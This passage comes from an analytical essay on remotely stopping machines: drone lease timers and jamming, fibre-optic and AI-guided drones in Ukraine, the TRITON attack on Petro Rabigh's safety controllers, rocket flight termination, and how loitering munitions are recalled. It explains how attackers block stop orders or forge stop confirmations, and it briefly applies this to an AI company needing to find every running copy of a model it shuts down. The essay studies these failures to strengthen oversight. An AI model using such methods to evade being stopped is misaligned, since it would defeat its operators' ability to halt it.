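or about 47 minutes. The table compares this with other lease lengths, in dollars per hour of operation. Its last column applies when a jammer causes the outages and makes every one of them outlast the lease.

| Lease | False stops | Blocked stops | Total | Total with a jammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 43 | 2 | 45 | 102 |
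| 47 minutes | 2 | 8 | 10 | 108 |
| 2 hours | 0 | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| 24 hours | 0 | 240 | 240 | 340 |

The best lease depends much more on how long outages last than on the costs. Doubling the cost of a false stop adds only about eight minutes to the best lease, whereas doubling the average outage to 24 minutes raises it to about 77 minutes. The best lease doesn't fall to zero until the damage is 50 times greater, at $500,000 an hour.

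The formula simplifies by assuming that renewals arrive constantly, so the machine always has a full lease left when the link breaks. It also treats every blocked stop order as delayed for the full lease, although the link may come back sooner and let the order through.

### When a jammer sets the length of the outage

The formula works because most accidental outages are short, so a fairly long lease outlasts them. But a jammer can keep transmitting until the lease runs out. The chance of a false stop then rises from e^(−T/μ) to 1, and lengthening the lease saves nothing. With as many attacks as there were accidental outages, the 47-minute lease costs 108 dollars an hour instead of 10. The jammer can also attack more often, and one attack an hour would cost the owner more than 1,000 dollars an hour.

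An adversary who wants the stop to fail can wait until the owner needs to stop the machine, then jam the link with the same equipment. The machine keeps running until its lease expires and does up to $7,800 in damage.

The owner can limit the worst case by choosing a lease short enough that a blocked stop costs no more than a false one. In this example, that lease is F/D, or six minutes. But accidental outages would then cause so many false stops that, even without an attacker, the total cost would be about 62 dollars an hour, or six times the minimum.

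Gray and Cheriton's guarantee has a similar gap. Their leases keep files consistent when messages go missing, and the failures only reduce performance. That means a short delay for a file server, but it may make a drone fall out of the sky, so an adversary might want to cause such a failure. The guarantee also excludes certain malicious faults, such as a forged renewal, so each renewal needs the same authentication as a stop order.

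A long lease can still help if the enemy cannot keep jamming. A jammer needs power, the aircraft may fly out of range, and the jammer's transmissions reveal its location. A participant interviewed for Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, said that they often send one drone to find and destroy the jamming station before the rest follow. If that usually takes 20 minutes, a 30-minute lease will outlast most jamming. The owner then has to base the lease on how long an enemy can jam, which cannot be estimated from records of past faults.

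### Jamming over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested radio links more severely than any of these examples. Sweijs and colleagues report that jamming constantly brings down reconnaissance and attack drones at the front. One Ukrainian operator told them of losing 15 Mavics, small commercial drones used for reconnaissance, in one day.

In February 2026, the British politician Tom Tugendhat wrote in the newsletter *Drone Wars* that only about 30% of Ukrainian drones get through Russian defences, and he used this as a measure of how good Russian jamming is. The figure probably overstates the effect of jamming, since guns and nets stop drones too. Schwennesen argues in *Eyewitness to war* that interference with control links has not broken Ukraine's small-drone force, and that the video link is the more serious weakness. Almost all first-person-view (FPV) drones are useless without it, because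 the pilot steers by watching live pictures from an on-board camera.

Drone makers first responded to jamming by moving to other frequencies. Molloy reports that in 2023 FPV drones mainly used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands. By 2025 they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz, and many also hopped rapidly between frequencies. Jammers had to cover a much wider range, and there were not enough of them to do it everywhere.

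A supplier can also cut a link without jamming it. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that the block was already weakening Russian attacks on distant supply lines but was unlikely to end them. Russian forces had been using smuggled and stolen terminals to control some of their long-range attack drones, according to *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* by Euromaidan Press. They have since moved faster towards mesh networks, in which every drone relays messages for the others, so a jammer has to silence all of them to cut off the network.

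### Control through a glass fibre

The surest way to keep a link open is to avoid radio. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass cable as it flies, which carries the pilot's commands and the video. Molloy dates the first documented Russian use of such a drone to March 2024.

Production has grown quickly. Ukraine's military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through its main procurement agency in 2025, and by April 2026 it had received another batch more than 92% as large, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026).

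They are still a minority of the drones along the front, at no more than 15%, according to a Ukrainian military analyst quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). Euromaidan Press cites an estimate that they make up 60% of Russian FPV drones in certain key sectors. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the first covers all types of drone and the whole front. But Ukraine's commander-in-chief has also said that his country is "catching up".

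In January 2026 most fibre-optic drones reached 15 to 25 kilometres. Molloy reports that some have since reached 40 to 50, and that Russia is reportedly extending the range to 65. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, so the drone can carry less explosive. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, drones had to fly slowly to keep their cables from snagging on trees, and Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Cost is another limit. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about 300 dollars to about 2,500, while a whole radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as 350.

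A fibre-optic cable protects a drone's control link from jamming without weakening recall. As long as the cable holds, the pilot can call off an attack until the last moment. This matters most for the ambush drones that Molloy describes, which land in enemy territory and wait for a vehicle to pass. A pilot who sees an ambulance instead of an army truck can leave the drone where it is.

A fibre-optic drone's cable can break, and other drones sometimes cut it by flying across it. Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) reports that most systems now carry a backup radio for this reason. A drone relying on that radio is as easy to jam as any other radio-controlled drone, so it also needs a default action for when it loses its link.

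### Targeting without a link

The other way to defeat a jammer is to build a drone that can finish its mission without a radio link. Sweijs and colleagues call the loss of usable radio links the "primary driver" of Ukraine's work on AI-enabled drones. They describe two main techniques. One lets a drone navigate without radio or satellite signals by comparing its camera images with the expected view. In the other, called pixel-locking, a person approves a target on the video screen and the drone locks on to that part of the picture. If jamming then cuts the link, the drone steers itself the rest of the way.

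Tugendhat writes that half of all the drones Ukraine bought in 2025 were meant to have some form of AI guidance, compared with less than 1% before. That is a broad category, and a drone that follows a target its pilot has chosen needs far less independence than one that looks for targets by itself.

The difference also determines how long the owner may be unable to recall the drone. If a drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour loses its link as it locks on to a target 500 metres away, the pilot loses 30 seconds in which to change their mind. A drone that spends two hours out of contact, searching for its own targets, may strike two hours after anyone could last have stopped it. By then the vehicles in its search area may belong to its own side, or to civilians fleeing the fighting.

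Autonomy defeats jamming because the system continues by default when it loses its link. Jamming can no longer cause a false stop, but it can still block a real order to stop, which can hurt the people doing the jamming. Suppose a pilot sends a drone towards a truck and then sees children beside it. If the truck's crew switches on a jammer, the pilot's order to abort may not get through, in which case the drone attacks anyway.

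A drone that chooses its own targets could still carry a radio to receive recall orders. The War Zone points out that such a drone is harder to detect because it transmits nothing, and adding a receiver would not change that. But jamming would block the orders. The receiver would also give an enemy a way to send forged orders, so some owners may prefer to leave it out. Limits set before launch, like the timer in a self-neutralising mine, need no radio link, but they can't adjust to anything that happens after launch.

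A lease could apply only to the attack. The drone would navigate by itself, but it could strike only if it had received permission within, say, the past ten minutes. Otherwise it would fly home or to a safe place to land. A jammer could then send the drone away but could not make it crash, and an owner who changed their mind would wait at most ten minutes for the permission to expire. Pixel-locking instead lets the attack go ahead after the link fails. At a front where jamming is nearly constant, a drone that turned back each time would rarely hit anything.

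## Carrying out the stop and checking that it worked

Even if a stop order arrives intact or a lease expires on time, the equipment that carries out the stop must work. The Snark missile's destruct system lacked power, so the officers' signals had no effect.

### Keeping the stop separate from the machine

Equipment that stops a machine has to work when the machine has gone wrong, so the two should share as little as possible. Engineers try to give the stopping equipment its own power, sensors, processor and network.

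A chemical reactor might have a control computer that keeps the pressure at 10 bar by adjusting a feed valve, and an automatic stop that shuts off the feed at 15 bar. If the stop uses the same pressure gauge as the computer and the gauge sticks at 10, the computer may keep feeding the reactor and the stop won't act. If the stop is a program on the same computer, one crash disables both. If closing the valve requires electricity from the computer's power supply, a power cut can leave it open. If the computer and the stop share a network, an intruder who gets into one can probably get into the other.

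Refineries and chemical plants achieve this separation with a safety instrumented system. It has sensors that measure the process, controllers that compare the readings with set limits, and valves or breakers that bring the plant to a safe state. E&E News compares the controllers to a household circuit breaker because they shut the process down without waiting for human approval. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Cybersecurity White Paper* names IEC 61511 as the standard for these systems in the process industries.

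Many plants use three control channels and let any two of them stop the process. In the earlier example, where either of two channels could stop the machine, the chance of a failed stop was 0.01% and the chance of a false stop was about 2%. With three such channels and two needed to stop the machine, each chance is about 0.03%. This arrangement prevents nearly all the false stops and raises the chance of a failed one by only about 0.02 percentage points.

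Schneider Electric's *Why triple modular redundancy matters in safety systems* (2022) makes a similar case for three-channel systems, which the company sells. It argues that a two-channel system must halt after a fault because it has no majority to follow. Voting doesn't prevent every false stop, though. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip* describes a turbine that shut down when only one of its three safety controllers had failed.

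### Three ways to stop a machine

Machine designers distinguish three categories of stop by what happens to the power.

| Category | What happens | Example | What the stop relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | A press whose brake engages when it loses power | Very little |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest, then the power goes off | A heavy spinning drum that would otherwise coast for minutes | Working controls until the drum is still |
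| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest and the power stays on | A robot arm holding up a load | Working controls for as long as the halt lasts |

ISO's emergency-stop standard allows only category 0 and category 1 stops. A category 2 stop is useful for a pause, but the machine could start moving again if its controls failed.

Stopping a drone involves the same choice. Cutting the motors resembles category 0, landing and then switching off resembles category 1, and hovering resembles category 2. Cutting the motors relies least on the drone's own systems but does the most damage. Landing is much safer, but it needs working navigation, which may be what has failed.

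Designers can partly get around this with a separate timer. The machine gets, say, five seconds to slow down under its own control, and then the timer cuts the power whether it has slowed or not. An attacker who has taken over the controls can waste the five seconds but can't keep the power on.

### How often an untested stop fails

A stop can sit broken for months without anyone noticing, because nobody has needed it. Suppose it breaks at a rate of λ per hour and the owner tests it every T hours, repairing any fault at once. Just after a test, the chance that the stop is broken is zero. It then rises steadily to about λT just before the next test, so the average chance that the stop fails when somebody needs it is

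λT / 2

For λ = 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 57 years, a yearly test (T = 8,760 hours) gives 0.88%. This means the plant is without protection for an average of 77 hours a year. Monthly tests reduce the 0.88% to 0.07%.

A second channel also helps. If either channel can stop the plant and the two fail independently, the average chance that both are broken is (λT)²/3, or about 0.01% with yearly tests. This is slightly higher than 0.88% squared, because the chance of being broken peaks for both channels at the same time, just before a test.

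Real channels are rarely independent. They may come from the same factory, sit in the same hot cabinet and depend on the same technician. If 10% of failures hit both channels at once, the average chance of a failed stop is about 0.1%, ten times the chance with independent channels. Shared failures account for nearly all of that 0.1%. In this example, one channel tested monthly is slightly more reliable than two channels tested yearly.

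IEC 61511 grades safety functions by their average chance of failure. Its second level covers chances between 1% and 0.1%, and its third covers 0.1% to 0.01%. The single channel is in the range for the second level with yearly tests, and would be in the range for the third with monthly tests.

The formula assumes that a test finds every fault, but a full test of the feed valve would stop production. Engineers sometimes move a valve only part of the way instead. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it will shut tightly.

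### Why these sums fail against an attacker

Under the formula, a broken stop and a dangerous condition coincide only by chance. If the reactor's pressure gets out of control once every ten years and the stop fails 0.88% of the time, the two coincide about once every 1,140 years on average. With two channels that share some failures, the average interval rises to about 10,400 years.

An attacker can disable the stop first and then cause a danger or wait for one, so the two don't have to coincide by chance. Attackers also look for a flaw that disables both channels, which can raise the share of failures that affect both from 10% to 100%.

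Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody disables both channels and then overheats the reactor. On average, the plant would have a disaster about once a century, and adding another identical channel would make almost no difference. More frequent tests would help only if they could reveal the tampering. A test that opens and closes the valve might pass even if an intruder has changed the pressure at which the controller acts.

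### The TRITON attack

In 2017 intruders tried to take over the safety instrumented system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. A later US indictment doesn't name the plant, but SecurityWeek reports that the security community knew which one it was. The malware, TRITON, is named after the plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric.

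According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers designed TRITON to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing to run normally. In other words, they were preparing for an emergency stop to fail. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* reports that the first controller they infected was connected to burner management and sulphur recovery systems, where a malfunction could cause explosions or release toxic gas.

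The attackers had also broken into the separate computer system that ran the plant, according to Control Engineering's *Advice from the Triton cybersecurity incident*. With control of both, they might have been able to create a dangerous condition and prevent the safety system from responding.

The plant's safety system was nominally separate, but its network was not properly isolated, a failure for which *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) faults the owner. The intruders worked their way from the office network to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers.

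A physical key on each controller should still have stopped the attackers, because the controller accepted new code only when the key was in the "program" position. But staff had left some keys in that position while the plant was running, and had left the cabinets unlocked. Operators saw alarms about the keys and, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), dismissed them because the plant's procedures only required operators to acknowledge the alarms once a day.

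On 2 June an early version of the malware caused a fault in one controller, and within minutes the refinery shut down. Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests on site, took the controller to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They attributed the shutdown to a mechanical failure, and the refinery restarted after a week. The intruders were still inside the network and had two more months to work.

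On 4 August the attackers installed a new version, which spread to six controllers and shut the refinery down again. E&E News reports that the engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Investigators later found that the controllers' redundant processors had compared their code and detected a mismatch. This redundancy saved the plant, but might not have if the malware had changed every processor in the same way.

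Idaho National Laboratory reports that the second shutdown lasted ten days and cost the refinery about $938,000 in revenue. This seems low for a company with sales of about $25 million a day. E&E News reports that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain the figure. People familiar with the investigation told E&E that the attackers probably hadn't meant to cause the August shutdown. They had wanted to keep their access and wait, but the false stop revealed their presence.

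This time the engineers searched more widely and noticed unusual traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations. Investigators came from Saudi Aramco, the national oil company and a part-owner of the refinery, and at first could not rule out an insider. They found the TRITON files among a lot of other malware. The intruders realised the investigators had spotted them, deleted files to hide evidence and fought to keep their access, even redirecting the staff's login codes. Aramco's specialists could not get them out, so the refinery hired FireEye, an American security company.

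In October 2018, FireEye stated with "high confidence" that a Russian state research institute, TsNIIKhM, was behind the activity. Suspicion had first fallen on Iran, which had an obvious motive, and a hacking group linked to its government had probed the refinery's networks. Part of FireEye's evidence against the institute was that someone had used an internet address registered to it to read public reports about TRITON. FireEye said it had no specific evidence that the institute had built the malware. It also could not rule out that employees had acted without permission, though it thought this less plausible.

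The US Treasury sanctioned the institute in October 2020, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware*. In March 2022 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer there. The indictment is only an allegation, but it matches FireEye's conclusion.

The motive is less clear, because Russia and Saudi Arabia were on good terms in 2017. Some observers have suggested that the attackers used the refinery to practise before attacking other targets. The indictment gives this some support, since it alleges that in 2018 the same people researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to hack the company that owned them.

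The head of the security company Dragos described TRITON as "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people". TRITON could have helped to kill people, but that doesn't prove the attackers intended it to. They never caused a dangerous condition, and they may have wanted only the ability to cause one during a future conflict.

Jeffries and colleagues recommend adding protection that doesn't depend on a programmable controller. For example, a pressure relief valve can use a spring that holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to open it, and a spring can't be reprogrammed over a network. Relay logic, which uses electrical switches to carry out simple logic, is also harder to attack than software. These devices are a last layer of protection and can't replace a computer, because they do far less. A relief valve can release pressure, for instance, but it can't shut down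 a burner in the right order. If the safety system itself is in doubt, people can also watch the process and shut it down by hand.

### Destroying a rocket in flight

Unlike operational nuclear missiles, test rockets and space launchers carry a flight termination system, which may have only seconds to work if the rocket strays towards a town. A safety officer can send the order to end the flight by radio or, on newer rockets, an onboard computer can give it after checking the rocket's position against limits set before launch. Jamming the command link can't block the computer's order, because the computer needs no radio link to decide.

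US launch rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required an analysis showing, with 95% confidence, a predicted reliability of 0.999, or no more than one failure in 1,000 uses. Proving this by testing alone would take thousands of tests without a failure. A system with a reliability of only 0.999 has a 0.999ⁿ chance of n successes in a row, which doesn't fall below 5% until n reaches 2,995. By the same reasoning, the roughly 80 tests that the American digital system had supported without a failure by 2011 would show a reliability of only about 96%, even if every test had exercised the whole system.

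Engineers can't blow up 3,000 rockets to check a destruct system, so they test the parts separately and analyse how they work together. The rules require them to look for any single failure that could disable the system, and for "sneak circuits", unintended electrical paths that could block the command or fire the charge by accident. Redundant parts must also be physically and electrically separate, so that damage to one leaves the other working. Batteries need careful testing, as the Snark shows, and the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), which US test ranges share, has separate test requirements for seven kinds of them.

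The Federal Register (2025) describes two classes of rocket flight safety system under newer US rules, "highly reliable" and "reduced reliability". A less reliable system may be enough when a stray rocket would endanger few people.

The first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, showed that a correct stop command may not take effect immediately. The rocket left its planned path, and its onboard safety system issued the destruct command. The FAA (2023), the US aviation regulator, wrote that the vehicle broke up only after an "unexpected delay". Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, put the delay at nearly a minute, according to Fortune (2023).

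T_detect, T_decide and T_transmit were all short, and T_halt took up the rest of the time budget. A rocket moving at 500 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in a minute. If Starship had been heading for a populated area, a minute could have been far too long.

The final investigation report listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX upgraded the system, and MyRGV reports that it triggered termination again on the second flight that November, in line with its flight safety rules. One later success is encouraging but is weak evidence that the system would work 999 times in 1,000.

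### Finding out whether the machine has stopped

An operator who orders the reactor's feed valve to close might receive three kinds of signal. The controller can acknowledge the order, but it might do so even if the valve is stuck. A switch on the valve can show that it has closed, but liquid might still flow through a leak or a bypass. A flow meter in the pipe can show that nothing is passing through, and this is the best evidence because it measures what the operator wanted to stop.

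The halt also has to be complete. If an operator orders 100 drones to land and 97 report that they have, the other three may have crashed, lost radio contact or kept flying. The operator needs a list of every drone that was in the air and a way to look for any that don't reply, such as radar. An AI company that stops a model has the same difficulty if it doesn't know where all the copies are running, and so does a government that has to audit a shutdown it ordered.

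A machine that has gone silent may still be running, so the operator should set a deadline for confirmation that it has stopped and have a second way to stop it if no confirmation arrives.

If the operator uses the backup stop only when the machine doesn't confirm that it has halted, the confirmation is worth attacking. Suppose the main stop and the backup each fail once in 100 times, independently, so that both fail once in 10,000. An attacker who can block the main stop and forge the confirmation doesn't need to defeat the backup, because the operator never tries it. Using both stops every time would remove this weakness, but the backup is usually harsher. For example, it may cut power to a whole building.

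Authenticating the machine's reply helps only against attackers who don't control the machine. The operator can send a fresh random number with each order and require the machine to include it in a signed reply, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old confirmation. But an attacker who controls the machine can use its key to sign a false report.

Operators therefore need evidence from something the attacker doesn't control. For a motor, this could be a separate speed sensor or a meter on the power cable, with its own wiring to the control room. Control Engineering notes that years before TRITON, Idaho National Laboratory had demonstrated how an attacker could feed operators false information through a plant's control system. A flow meter that reports through the same system would add little protection. Operators can also send someone to look at the valve, which is slow but difficult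 to fake.

An attacker can also make a successful stop look like a failure. If the operator of a reactor believes it is still running, they may cut the power to the whole site and cause damage that the first stop had avoided. A second, independent reading protects against this too, but if the two readings disagree, the operator has to decide quickly which one to believe. If letting the machine run would be more dangerous than an unnecessary second shutdown, they should assume that it is still running.

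After an unexplained stop, the owner also has to find the cause before restarting, which Petro Rabigh failed to do in June. According to Dark Reading, the indictment alleges that Gladkikh got back into the company's network weeks after the August shutdown and searched its files for information on how the refinery had responded.

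## How loitering weapons limit recall

A loitering munition may be 200 kilometres away when its owner wants to stop it, so the owner can't walk over and check that it has stopped, as an engineer at a refinery can with a valve. Often the owner doesn't know what the weapon is about to attack, because it took off before anyone had found a target.

### From launch to impact

*Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) divides a loitering weapon's flight into four stages: launch, navigation, loitering and attack. The crew first programs the weapon with an area to search and a description of the target, such as a band of radar frequencies or the appearance of a tank. An autopilot flies the weapon to the area, where it circles while its computer compares the sensor readings with the description. Some weapons dive as soon as something matches, but with others an operator first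 looks at the camera picture and decides whether to attack. The warhead explodes on impact or just above the target.

If a loitering weapon has a camera and a working two-way link, a person can intervene at four points. They can choose the search area before launch, redirect the weapon in flight, inspect a target before approving the attack, and call off the dive. Without a link, they can only choose the search area.

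Homing missiles also steer themselves, but they have far less time to search. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares two weapons that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and travels about 55 miles before it explodes. The Harpy, a loitering munition, could search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles, and its maker, IAI, now claims nine hours. A crew fires a HARM at a particular target, but IAI advertises that crews can launch a Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

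### Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy and the Harop. The Harpy, which dates from the 1980s, flies to its search area, listens for radar signals in the frequency bands its crew selected, and dives on a match without asking for human approval. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales sheet, calls it "fully autonomous and independent". The crew decides to destroy any enemy radar in a certain area, and which radar the Harpy hits depends on which are transmitting.

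The Harpy's abort function is automatic. If the radar it is attacking shuts down, the weapon breaks off and goes back to circling. The enemy can therefore stop the attack by turning off the radar, while the crew that launched the weapon may have no way to stop it. Shutting down gains the enemy little, though, because a radar that is off can't guide missiles and the Harpy is still overhead.

IAI developed an optional data link for the Harpy around 2000 to let an operator assign targets from a distance. Bode and Watts could not verify which mode armed forces use.

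The Harop, which IAI unveiled in 2009, has a camera and a two-way link. The operator watches the video, picks a target and orders the attack. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) states that the operator can abort the attack, and the company says the same weapon can then attack again. But Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, quote analysts who say the Harop can home in on radars with no human involvement. The difference between the two weapons may therefore depend partly on how their owners use them.

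The smaller Mini Harpy has both a camera and a radar seeker. IAI offers it with an operator in control or, as an option, fully autonomous. The company says an operator in control can stop an attack up to the last moment. Two Mini Harpies on the same launcher could therefore differ in whether anyone can recall them.

Infantry units use much smaller weapons, such as the Polish Warmate and the Turkish Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter. Their operators normally watch through a camera.

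| Weapon | Endurance | Range | What normally starts the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 9 hours | 200 km | A matching radar signal |
| Harop | 9 hours | 200 km | An operator |
| Mini Harpy | 60 to 80 minutes | 100 km | Either |
| Warmate | 60 minutes | 30 km | An operator |
| Kargu-2 | 30 minutes | 10 km | An operator, according to its maker |

These are mostly the makers' own figures, and they vary. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) gives an endurance of one hour, while the company's product page lists at least 80 minutes. Brookings puts the Harop's endurance at only six hours. Bode and Watts describe the Harpy's 200 kilometres as a communication range, and the weapon can fly further than that. Once it is out of range, its operators can't recall it, even though it may have plenty of fuel left.

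### Abort, divert, return, disarm, self-destruct

Some makers of loitering weapons advertise that an operator can "abort", but an aborted weapon usually doesn't fly home. Aborting only breaks off the attack, which leaves an armed aircraft in the sky. Diverting the weapon sends it somewhere else, returning it means flying it back and landing it, disarming it makes the warhead unable to explode, and self-destruction destroys it before it reaches anyone.

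| | Harpy | Harop | Mini Harpy with an operator | Other camera-guided types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | Only automatically, when the radar goes silent | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Divert | A newer version can go to a preset second target or crash site | Yes | Yes, while searching | Usually |
| Return | Not advertised | Not advertised | Not advertised | Some models |
| Disarm | Not advertised | Not advertised | Not advertised | Some models can land inert |
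| Self-destruct | Not advertised | Not advertised | Not advertised | Depends on the model |

"Not advertised" refers to IAI's 2025 sales sheets, which may omit functions that a manual would list. The weapons may have safety functions that the company doesn't publicize, perhaps for the same reason that Strategic Air Command didn't want destruct devices on its missiles.

If these weapons really can't land or disarm, aborting an attack mostly gives the operator more time. Suppose a Harop's operator calls off an attack in the eighth hour of flight because an ambulance has pulled up. The weapon has about an hour of fuel left. The operator can then find another target, wait for the ambulance to leave, or steer the weapon to an empty field, where its warhead may lie unexploded until somebody finds it. Only the last option comes close to a safe state, and the owner still has to dispose of the bomb.

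Brookings cites a warning from the UN's disarmament research institute that an enemy could feed a munition misleading data, which might make it crash away from its target or even return, still deadly, to where it came from. A crew that wants its munitions back therefore needs to be sure that they disarm before they return.

### The last 20 seconds

Even a good abort function works only if the weapon receives the order before it hits its target. The following figures are illustrative and don't come from any test.

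Suppose a munition starts its final approach 2,000 metres from a military truck, at 100 metres per second, which is close to the 200 knots that IAI gives for the Mini Harpy. The approach lasts 20 seconds. Just as it begins, a school bus stops beside the truck. The operator needs 10 seconds to notice the bus and 5 to decide, and the order takes 2 seconds to reach the weapon. That leaves the munition 3 seconds, or 300 metres, to pull out of its dive.

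If the approach starts at 1,000 metres, it lasts only 10 seconds, and the order to abort arrives 7 seconds after the explosion.

Starting further away doesn't fully solve this, because the bus may arrive at any moment. If it appears when the munition is less than 1,700 metres from the truck, this operator is too late to call off the attack. A quadcopter flying at 20 metres per second covers only 340 metres in the same 17 seconds. Slower weapons are easier to call off at a given distance, but their operators often start the attack from closer in.

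Seventeen seconds may be pessimistic for an operator who is watching a single screen and expecting trouble, but optimistic for one with several weapons in the air. WB Group, which makes the Warmate, claims that one person can "effectively control" up to ten of them in a coordinated attack. If all ten dive together for 20 seconds, that person has two seconds to look at each picture.

### How a launch decision ages

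If nobody looks at the target again after launch, the attack depends on a judgment that gets older by the hour.

As a second illustration, suppose that changes which ought to cancel the attack, such as the arrival of civilians, happen at an average rate of 0.05 per hour, or once every 20 hours, and are equally likely at any time. The chance that at least one has happened after t hours is

1 − e^(−0.05t)

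The chance is 2.5% after half an hour and 36% after nine hours. If the weapon is equally likely to find its target at any point in those nine hours, the average chance is about 19%.

The rate matters as much as the endurance, and it depends on the place. The rates here are invented too:

| Cancelling changes per hour | Chance after 30 minutes | Chance after 9 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005, perhaps an isolated radar site | 0.25% | 4.4% |
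| 0.05 | 2.5% | 36% |
| 0.5, perhaps a busy town | 22% | 99% |

On these figures, a small munition that searches a town for half an hour is about five times as likely to be acting on an outdated decision as a Harpy that has circled a remote radar site all day. A rule based only on flight time would wrongly treat the Harpy's decision as the more likely to be outdated.

An operator who inspects the target just before the attack leaves little time for circumstances to change afterwards. At the middle rate, the chance that a change would call for cancelling the attack during the 17 seconds that the abort took is about 1 in 4,000. The late abort is therefore a weakness of weapons like the Harop, but a much smaller one than having nobody inspect the target at all.

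The formula assumes that each change happens independently. A ceasefire is worse because it makes the orders of every unsupervised weapon in the air wrong at once.

### What the makers of 24 systems advertise

To study how much control operators keep over loitering munitions, Bode and Watts catalogued 24 models from companies in ten countries. Three mainly attack radars, eight attack armoured vehicles, and 13 attack soldiers and unarmoured vehicles. For each model, they recorded public information about automatic flight, automatic attack and the operator's role.

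All 24 loitering weapons in the study seem to have some form of automatic navigation. Makers advertise most of them as having a "human in the loop", and a majority nominally have an abort function. But at least eight also seem to have software that recognises targets or objects. According to the researchers' summary of the study, 14 can target people, and makers advertise 18 for use in populated areas.

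They conclude that direct human control of each attack is a widely accepted principle, but that many of the weapons have a latent ability to attack without it. The head of AeroVironment, which makes the American Switchblade, has similarly said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today".

The study has to rely heavily on information from the companies that sell the weapons. Bode and Watts used material from makers and defence ministries where they could, then turned to trade journalism, other catalogues and social media. They had not watched anyone test or use the weapons, and they could not find out what rules soldiers follow in the field. They also note that makers tend to emphasise autonomy to customers and play it down to the United Nations. An entry recording an abort function therefore means only that somebody has advertised or described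 one, and a commander can't judge from it how often the link holds long enough for the order to get through.

The researchers also chose the sample deliberately rather than at random. They picked leading makers, newcomers and weapons that had seen combat, and included a few weapons that never entered service, so "fourteen out of 24" is not an estimate of what armies have in their stores.

Bode and Watts favour a binding treaty, and they worked with Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. Their catalogue is public and links to its sources, so sceptics can check the counts. The counts support the finding about latent abilities well, but they give less support to the stronger claim that automation has already reduced the quality of human control, because nobody has measured that quality over time.

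### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) described an offensive a year earlier by forces of the Tripoli government against those of General Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, which it called "fire, forget and find". News outlets around the world then reported that a robot might have hunted people on its own for the first time.

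The panel found that Turkey had supplied the Kargu-2 to the government's side, in breach of an arms embargo, but the rest of its account is much less certain. The word "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone carried out any given attack. The panel described what the weapon's programming allowed, but did not report that anyone had seen it attack in an autonomous mode. It also did not say for certain that the weapon killed anybody, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out. The next paragraph of the panel's report mentions "significant casualties", but in context these seem to be Haftar's air-defence systems. For this whole part of the report, the panel cited confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analysis and social media.

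The chief executive of STM, which makes the Kargu-2, said that the weapon could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button". But in 2018 the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and it dropped the word "autonomous" from its description of the weapon after the UN report came out. Bode and Watts think that STM probably changed only the wording, not the weapon. That seems right given the timing, but it doesn't establish which mode anyone used in Libya.

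For recall, the missing data link matters more than the argument about who chose the target. STM's 2018 video also showed a fire-and-forget mode in which a person enters the target's coordinates before launch. A human has plainly chosen the target in that mode, but can't call off the attack if the weapon flies without a link.

### Weapons in use in 2025 and 2026

Since the study came out, attacks that drones finish without a link to their operators have become common in Ukraine. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, reports that large numbers of short-range quadcopters got AI guidance for the final approach in 2025. Larger fixed-wing drones followed in 2026.

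A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in about three months, or more than 100 a day. Most of those strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet has a range of over 200 kilometres, whereas the anti-personnel weapons in the 2023 study had a range of 50 kilometres at most.

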